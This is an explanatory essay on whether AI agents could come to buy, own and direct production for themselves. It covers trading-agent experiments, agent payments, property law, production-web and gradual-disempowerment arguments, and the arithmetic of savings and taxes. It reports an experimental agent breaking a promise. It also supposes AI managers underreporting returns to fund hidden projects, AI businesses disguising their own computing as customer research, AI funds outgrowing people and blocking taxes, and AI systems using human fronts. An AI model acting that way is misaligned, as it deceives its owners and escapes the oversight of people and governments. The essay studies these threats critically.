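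Machines could also take over production without buying anything for themselves. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) describe an economy where people own all the firms, but machines programmed to make more machines gradually displace the ones that make consumer goods.

### Experiments with trading agents

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether AI agents would start to trade without being told to. They put six identical agents, running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model, in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to stay in the simulation and 0.08 units each time it called the model, and it was permanently removed when its energy reached zero.

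Each day brought three cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units of energy. Only a correct solution created new energy, so an agent that never solved one would run out within two weeks. The agents could send messages, elect a leader and give each other energy. Zhang and Shang didn't tell them whether to trade, cooperate or keep promises.

In the main experiment, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles in six worlds, while in six others the leader had no power and the system assigned them at random. Across the 12 worlds, agents solved 62 puzzles, which created 944 units of energy, and made 86 transfers, which moved about 135 units. Of the 34 transfers to agents that didn't have enough energy for the next day's charge, 32 gave them enough. Borrowers also repaid 18 loans within a day. But in two worlds, no agent transferred anything.

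Agents also traded political favours. One asked another for its vote and promised it a puzzle in return. The first agent won the election, gave the puzzles to three others, and later admitted breaking its promise. Inequality was higher in worlds where the leader controlled the puzzles, but fewer puzzles went unassigned.

Further experiments, each with four worlds, changed one condition at a time. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents rescued each other. When running out of energy had no consequences, agents made one transfer and no rescues, compared with 41 transfers in matching worlds where energy mattered. The agents still competed for puzzles and ran against each other in 89 elections.

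These results suggest that the agents mostly wanted energy for what it let them do, so it was more like a running need than an end in itself. They kept competing for puzzles after solving them no longer helped them survive, which is closer to having a goal of their own. But developers train models to complete tasks, so the agents may have been doing what their training rewarded. Or they may have been imitating people, since models learn from a lot of human writing about markets and elections.

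The samples are also small, with only three worlds for each combination of model and leader's role in the main experiment. Zhang and Shang ran one world without puzzles, and no agent made a transfer in it, but a limit on model calls removed all six agents while they still had energy. The experimenters also acted as an outside customer, because they chose the puzzles and created energy for each solution. The experiments show that AI agents can trade and bargain with little prompting, but not that they could sustain an economy without people who wanted something from it.

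### What AI agents buy now

Outside the laboratory, the easiest purchases to count are those made through x402, a system introduced in May 2025 that lets software pay for online services in cryptocurrency. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics company Chainalysis. By mid-2025, software had made about 1,500 x402 payments on Base, the blockchain where much of this activity takes place. By the third quarter of 2026, the total had passed 138 million. More than 87 percent of these payments were for less than 10 cents.

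The amounts are tiny. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* counted about $52.7 million across 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025, an average of 26 cents each. American households spend that total in about 80 seconds. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of about $15 million across 109.6 million payments. A rival system from the payments companies Stripe and Tempo handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in 2026.

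Even these totals may exaggerate what agents buy. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the number of x402 payments is a poor measure of adoption, because anyone who wants the system to look popular can inflate it. The data company Bitquery examined similar payments on several blockchains and found that about nine tenths of the money did not involve an agent. Most of it passed through a single contract that moves digital dollars between blockchains.

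The totals also leave out purchases that agents make in other ways, such as by card on a shopper's behalf or through a company's account with a cloud provider. These could be much larger, but a shopper or a company pays for them.

The same is true of most x402 payments. Grigera Naón says that a developer puts money in the agent's digital wallet, and the agent spends it on computing, data and tools for checking code without asking for approval each time. These agents have some control over the money and some discretion in spending it, but they use both for the developer's task. Around 90 percent of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71 percent a year earlier. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work. It also suggests that most agents rely on people to refill their wallets.

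Stronger evidence of autonomous AI demand would be an agent that funded its wallet from its own sales, paid for its own computing, and spent the surplus on something no owner or client had asked for. None of these counts identifies such an agent.

### Can an AI system own property?

No country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. Two American states have ruled it out by denying AI legal personhood, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. The money an AI agent handles therefore belongs to a person or an organisation.

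The law could change, because legal persons don't have to be human. Companies own property and sign contracts. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with human guardians to act for it. Hadfield and Koh point out that states have always created legal identity. In ancient Athens, for instance, only registered citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court.

One proposal for holding AI agents to their contracts is that a government could require every agent to have a registered human or company that answers for everything it does. The agent's money would then still belong to someone else. But courts are usually reluctant to punish people for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an agent told to make a million dollars might do many things its owner didn't expect.

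The other approach would treat AI agents more like companies, able to sue and be sued. An agent that broke a $10,000 contract would then need $10,000 of its own for a court to seize, so the law would have to let it hold assets. Governments might allow this just to make contracts enforceable, without intending to create a new kind of buyer. Holding assets would give agents the control of funds that autonomous AI demand requires, but not goals of their own. They could still work for others, just as most companies own property but work for their shareholders.

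Company law may already come close. Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed software to manage a limited liability company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up such a company, hand its management to software and then withdraw as its last member, so that nobody owned it. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this.

An AI system could also control money without any legal right to it. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and software can store a key. That may be enough to rent a server for a few dollars. Buying land or a power station this way would be risky, because the seller could take the payment and keep the property, and the AI system would have no right to sue.

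## Could production drift away from human wants while people still own it?

Companies could make less and less that people want even if people kept their shares and AI systems never owned anything. In *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines how this could happen to a company that makes batteries for electric cars.

At first, people's purposes shape the company at every level. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the final customer is a mother who needs a car. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. The batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Alexander argues that if this happened everywhere, companies could keep opening mines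 and building factories, and the economy would show every sign of growth without any of it having a point.

Alexander raises an objection to his own story. The first companies must have sold to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so every company should lead back to a human customer. People also funded the first companies, so they should be the ultimate shareholders. He thinks a closed loop, in which a steel company and a robot company supply only each other, could form only by accident, because nobody would have a reason to pay for one.

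This objection is better at explaining why companies start than what they do later. A steelmaker that started by supplying carmakers can switch to supplying robot makers if the robot makers pay more. A government that wants a larger industrial base, for example, might also pay for a loop on purpose.

Alexander answers the objection by arguing that small errors could add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from a household, and each layer departs slightly from what the next one wants, the mine may end up doing something very different from what the household wants. If each layer preserves 99 percent of the purpose it receives, 37 percent of the original is left after a hundred layers. At 99.9 percent per layer, 90 percent is left, but at 95 percent, less than 1 percent is.

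In a supply chain, prices correct many of these errors. A steelmaker whose steel doesn't suit carmakers loses orders, however many layers separate it from the car buyer. Errors are more likely to add up where buyers can't judge what they are getting. For example, a household may own part of a pension fund, which hires a manager, who invests in another fund, which owns companies, but the household sees only a number on a statement. Alexander's example of activity with no clear human purpose also comes from finance. He mentions a plan to build floating platforms midway between New York and London so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic.

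### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies begin using AI software to advise their managers, and it works so well that they let it run the business. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities then start trading mostly with each other, forming what Critch calls the production web.

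People benefit from this at first. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators who judge companies by their effect on consumers can't make a case against them. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Eventually the companies no longer need to keep anyone content, and they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

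Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more remains. Critch infers that fixing any one company would not be enough, since others would take its place. But he chose the endings, so the stories illustrate this claim but are not evidence for it.

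Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users intend, asked Critch why the shareholders in the story end up with so little. A company whose AI served its shareholders faithfully would also automate everything, trade with the production web and reinvest most of its profits. It could be as productive as the others and still pay out when its shareholders asked. If a company refused to pay, Christiano thought, its AI would be failing at its job, and the remedy would be better AI.

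Critch replied that boards would give up control gradually. Checking on an AI chief executive slows the company down, so each board checks less often to keep up with its rivals, even though all of them would prefer that everyone checked more. This is a plausible account of how faithful AI could become less faithful, but it assumes that checks are slow enough to lose a company business. That may not be true if other AI systems can do much of the checking.

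Christiano also argued that competition would only very slowly shrink the wealth share of owners who consume part of their income. He compared a person who saves 95 percent with a world that saves 99 percent on average, and estimated that the person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return and the percentages refer to how much of it they reinvest, the share falls by only about a third. This is a strong argument that competition alone would not quickly ruin everyone who consumes something. But the calculation covers people who consume only 5 percent of what their wealth earns, and most people would want to consume more.

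### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could lose influence as customers and decision-makers without any AI system trying to take it. They think economies serve people today partly because people choose what to buy and partly because companies need workers. If AI takes over the work, most people lose their wages and much of their purchasing power. Managers, investors and shoppers also hand more decisions to AI because it can make them faster and better.

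At first, the loss is relative. People may be richer than ever, but they account for a shrinking share of spending, so companies focus more on other customers. The loss becomes absolute if those customers outbid people for necessities. Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year and spends $10,000 on food. Its income then doubles, but automated companies bid for farmland to use for data centres and solar panels, which raises the price of food tenfold. The same food now costs $100,000, the household's entire income.

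Kulveit and colleagues expect that if people lose influence in one area, they will lose it in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that needs them to work and pay taxes.

The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was far from convinced. He doubted that people had ever been in control of society, and thought American and Chinese AI systems were unlikely to band together against people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the argument doesn't depend on that. He said that if AI systems compete, the people who give theirs the most freedom will win, so everyone else has to do the same or lose.

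In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, drew a comparison with English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the new wealth it created. The comparison is imperfect because some aristocrats did well from coal mines and city property, but it shows that a group can own an economy's main asset and still lose its lead.

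In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett pointed out that most people don't regard the aristocracy's decline as a bad thing. He has argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could also be good from an impartial point of view. Whether it would be good may depend on who gains the power. The aristocrats lost influence to other people, and their descendants could still work, vote and own property. People who lost influence to AI might be unable to work, and they could not assume that the AI would care about them.

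### Who would receive the income?

The most detailed economic reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay. It points out that income has to go to somebody. If neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then replaces all the workers, output rises to 500, and owners receive all of it. People as a group still get all the income, which is now five times as large, but anyone who lived on wages and owned nothing now has none. The essay therefore predicts that economic power will become concentrated among a few people, not that all people will lose it. The accounting is correct, and it exposes a gap in the argument that lost wages alone would reduce people's share of spending. But the prediction assumes that people keep owning the capital and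 that ownership still lets them use the income.

The essay next argues that if AI systems could earn wages, competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. Suppose an AI accountant earns $10 an hour and uses $2 of computing. Others will rent computers to run more AI accountants until the wage falls to about $2. The AI accountants then have nothing left to save or spend on anything else, and the people who own the computers collect the rent. In a similar case in Korinek's model, machines receive only their upkeep and landowners receive the rest.

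A critic objected in the comments that, by the same reasoning, monkeys would be safe from people as long as people multiplied until they had barely enough to live on. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because people never had to pay monkeys rent, whereas AI systems would have to pay rent to human owners for as long as courts and police enforced the owners' property rights. A better objection from the same exchange is that some companies earn more than their costs for decades despite competition, because they have loyal customers or advantages of scale. An AI system might do the same, and could then save some of its earnings.

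If AI systems did earn much more than their running costs, the essay suggests that governments could tax the income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. But that income would be hard to define. Suppose an AI business takes in $100 and spends $60 on computing, half of it for its own projects, which it passes off as research for customers. Its reported profit is $40, so a 50 percent tax takes $20. If the tax office could tell the two kinds of computing apart, the profit would be $70 and the tax $35. Tax offices already have this problem with company cars and business lunches, but it would be harder to solve if only other AI systems understood what the computing was for.

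In reply to the essay, Kulveit said that both property and taxes depend on the state. The essay's author answered that this is already true today. But another participant noted that a person who loses their savings today can still work, whereas someone with no wage and no savings may starve. People who work can also strike, which gives a government a reason to respect their property, and it would lose that reason in an automated economy.

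### Owners who cannot judge their agents

According to the essay, owners with no special knowledge could keep up with AI by having AI systems invest for them. That works only if the systems pursue the owners' interests or the owners can tell when they don't.

Suppose AI managers earn 20 percent a year on people's wealth but report only 19 percent. They put the remaining 1 percent into projects that nobody asked for, which also grow by 20 percent a year. People consume 10 percent of their reported wealth each year, so it grows by 9 percent. After about 26 years, the unreported projects are as large as their reported wealth. People still own the whole economy, because the projects belong to companies they own, but they control only half of it.

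Competition would stop this if a rival manager reported 20 percent and attracted the customers. Competition would work less well if most managers ran on the same few AI models and had the same fault. The managers could also disguise the projects as investments that would pay off later, and an owner could not easily disprove this.

Ownership and control separated in large companies long ago. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means found that managers with few shares of their own controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance. Shareholders still receive large sums from such businesses. In 2024, companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, paid them more than $1.5 trillion through dividends and share repurchases. This is good evidence that owners can receive an income from businesses they don't understand.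 But many of those shareholders employ experts about as capable as the managers, and managers who mistreat shareholders risk losing their jobs or going to prison.

Kulveit's example of an owner without control is the British king. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from officials who collected customs duties for medieval kings. Those kings had a large say in setting the duties and spending the revenue, while today's king has almost none. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power gradually and without noticing. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was then beheaded, and James II fled when an invading army arrived. The example shows that a formal title can outlast the power behind it, but it is weak evidence that owners would lose that power without a fight.

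The essay accepts that a version of gradual disempowerment is coherent if AI systems only partly serve their owners. People would need AI to keep up with each other, but the AI would pass on less than 1 percent of the value it creates and use the rest for its own ends. The essay also offers a personal guess, not derived from data, that if AI reliably does what its users want, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or an AI-caused catastrophe.

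### The most patient saver

AI systems could also gain wealth openly if the law allowed them to own it. In the same 1928 paper as his savings model, Frank Ramsey concluded that if some people were more patient than others, the most patient would end up with all the capital and the rest would live at subsistence. The American economist Robert Becker proved a version of this result in 1980.

This happens because returns fall as capital accumulates. Suppose some families value consumption 2 percent less for each year they have to wait, and others 10 percent less. When capital earns 6 percent, saving is worthwhile for the patient families but not for the others, who spend some of their wealth each year. The patient families keep saving until the return falls to 2 percent. By then they own all the capital, and the others live on their wages. In a fully automated economy, the others would have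 no wages.

In the robot economy described earlier, the return stays at 20 percent, so impatient owners can still get richer, but more slowly. Owners whose impatience is 10 percent consume half of their return, so their wealth grows by 10 percent a year. An AI fund that reinvested everything would grow by 20 percent a year. Suppose such funds own themselves and start with 1 percent of all wealth.

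| Year | AI funds' wealth | People's wealth | AI funds' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 25 | 95 | 1,073 | 8% |
| 53 | 15,725 | 15,468 | 50% |
| 80 | 2.16 million | 203,000 | 91% |

The ratio of the funds' wealth to people's wealth grows by a factor of 1.2/1.1 each year. It starts at 1 to 99, so the funds catch up after

ln(99)/ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 53 years

People are 156 times as rich by then, so their loss is only relative. They would lose in absolute terms if the funds bid up the price of something people needed, such as land, whose supply didn't grow with the economy.

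The result depends heavily on people consuming more as they get richer. In the first year, they receive a return of 19.8 and consume half of it, or 9.9. If their wants stopped growing, and they kept consuming 9.9 a year and reinvested the rest, their wealth would soon grow almost as fast as the funds', and the funds would never hold more than 2 percent of the total.

Becker's result also assumes that savers never change their minds and that nobody taxes or mismanages their wealth. The case of Peter Thellusson, a British merchant who died in 1797, suggests how much these assumptions matter. He left about £600,000 to grow untouched until every descendant alive at his death had died. People feared that the fund would become dangerously large, and in 1800 Parliament limited how long similar funds could accumulate, usually to 21 years, although Thellusson's own will stood. When his heirs finally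 received the money in the 1850s, legal costs and bad management had used up most of the growth. A capable AI manager might avoid such waste, but Parliament could still restrict such funds further.

A tax could also hold the funds' share constant. The funds' wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 a year and people's by 1.1, so a yearly tax of about 8.3 percent on the funds' wealth is enough, since 1.2 × (1 − 0.083) = 1.1. This takes half of their return. The tax would be easiest to introduce while the funds were small, since with 1 percent of wealth they could do little to resist it. With 50 percent, they might have enough influence to block it.

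### When a few people own everything

The same arithmetic applies if only people can own wealth. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation would make inequality among people grow without limit. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless governments redistribute it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers, so as owners accumulated more machines, returns on capital fell and wages rose. If AI and robots can fully replace workers, this would no longer happen. Patel expects the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up controlling galaxies.

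Suppose a family owns 0.001 percent of the world's wealth, which is roughly $5 billion today. If its impatience is 2 percent and everyone else's is 10 percent, its wealth grows by 18 percent a year in the robot economy, while everyone else's grows by 10 percent. After about 164 years, the family owns half of the world's wealth. Five or six generations of heirs would have to keep saving nearly all their income, without dividing the fortune through quarrels or giving it away. An AI manager with fixed instructions could make that easier.

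Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme." It lists several assumptions in such arguments, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax.

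Spending on human workers, wear on machines and competition could each change the result. If owners spend 5 percent of all income on teachers, performers and other people whom they prefer to machines, workers receive that 5 percent however capable the machines become. Owners also have to pay for wear on their machines before they can get richer. A machine that earns 25 a year and needs 5 of repairs leaves its owner 20. If competition halves the machine's earnings, the owner keeps 7.5, less than half the previous amount. Falling returns would slow the growth of large fortunes but would not by themselves make ownership more equal.

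In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, Mowshowitz complains that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated, including some false ones. One assumption behind the 164 years is that the family keeps its legal rights throughout. A family that owned a tenth of the world would be an obvious target for taxation or confiscation unless it also controlled the government.

Access to investments affects who becomes an owner. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of Trammell and Patel's essay, argues that AI investments are increasingly closed to ordinary people because companies stay private for longer. Its example is the software company Databricks, which raised $4 billion from private investors in its twelfth lettered funding round. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public will give ordinary investors access to one leading developer, but only after earlier investors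 have made large gains. These barriers favour some people over others, but they don't favour AI systems over people, since most AI systems would face them too.

If a few hundred families owned everything, production would still serve human wants, but not those of most households. The owners could not eat a million times as much bread as an ordinary family, so much of the output would go to other things they wanted, such as rockets, monuments or power over each other. Displaced workers would get only what the owners or the government chose to give them.

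### Taxes and ownership rules

To keep people in charge, Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue from AI, rules requiring human oversight, and AI delegates that represent people's interests while keeping up with other AI systems. They also consider restricting what AI systems can own. Mowshowitz doubts that these measures would be enough. He expects AI companies to move to countries with looser rules, and AI systems to hire people as fronts. He also thinks human overseers might approve whatever they saw because they couldn't make better decisions themselves.

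A ban on AI ownership would prevent self-owned funds from openly outgrowing people. It would not stop managers from hiding part of the return, because they can do that even when people own everything. Delegates could help owners with this second problem if an owner could use one AI system to audit another. They would fail if both systems had the same fault or if nobody could tell which one to believe.

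Taxing all capital, as Trammell and Patel propose, could also slow growth. In the robot economy, a 50 percent tax on returns would cut what owners earn from 20 percent a year to 10 percent. Owners whose impatience is also 10 percent would then have no reason to increase their wealth, which had been growing by 10 percent a year. The economy would stop growing unless somebody reinvested the revenue. A government could do that through a public fund that owned shares on its citizens' behalf.

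*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone some of the revenue from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. This income wouldn't depend on a new government decision every year. But if people spent all of the returns, their investments would never grow, and in an economy growing by 10 percent a year, their share of the wealth would halve about every seven years. If their investments returned 20 percent a year, they would have to reinvest half of the returns to keep their share.

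Alaska has tried a modest version. Since 1982, it has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000, out of a fund built from oil revenue. The programme is popular, but in 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. If people relied on such payments for their whole income, they would need much stronger legal protection.

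### Rivalry between states

Competition between countries could lead people to choose production over consumption even if AI served them perfectly. In one of Critch's stories, some countries adopt looser rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must loosen theirs or become less important. Governments may also want factories for their armies. Such production has a human purpose, because people want to be safe from their rivals, but it could take up most of an economy's output.

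Suppose two countries start with robot economies of equal size. In one, people consume 40 percent of the steel and the economy grows by 10 percent a year. In the other, people consume 8 percent and the economy grows by 18 percent a year. The second economy is twice as large as the first after ten years and ten times as large after 33. A government that expected a war would find it hard to let people go on consuming 40 percent of the steel.

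Giving people a fixed amount sets a country back much less, although how much depends on when the rivalry begins. A country that starts with 1,000 robots and gives people 200 tonnes of steel a year ends up about half the size of a rival that gives them nothing. If it has 8,000 robots when the rivalry begins, the same 200 tonnes are 5 percent of its output, and it ends up only about 6 percent smaller. This helps explain why Christiano and Critch disagreed about competition. Both thought supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but Critch worried about what governments and companies would sacrifice early on.

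Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, argued in the same discussion that the leading powers could force a slowdown and are few enough to make a bargain feasible. They have avoided nuclear war for decades, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if competition was about to kill everyone, including their leaders. This argument gives good reason to expect countries to stop short of letting their people starve, but weaker reason to expect agreement on how much people should consume beyond that, because each government would gain by secretly investing a little more than it had promised.
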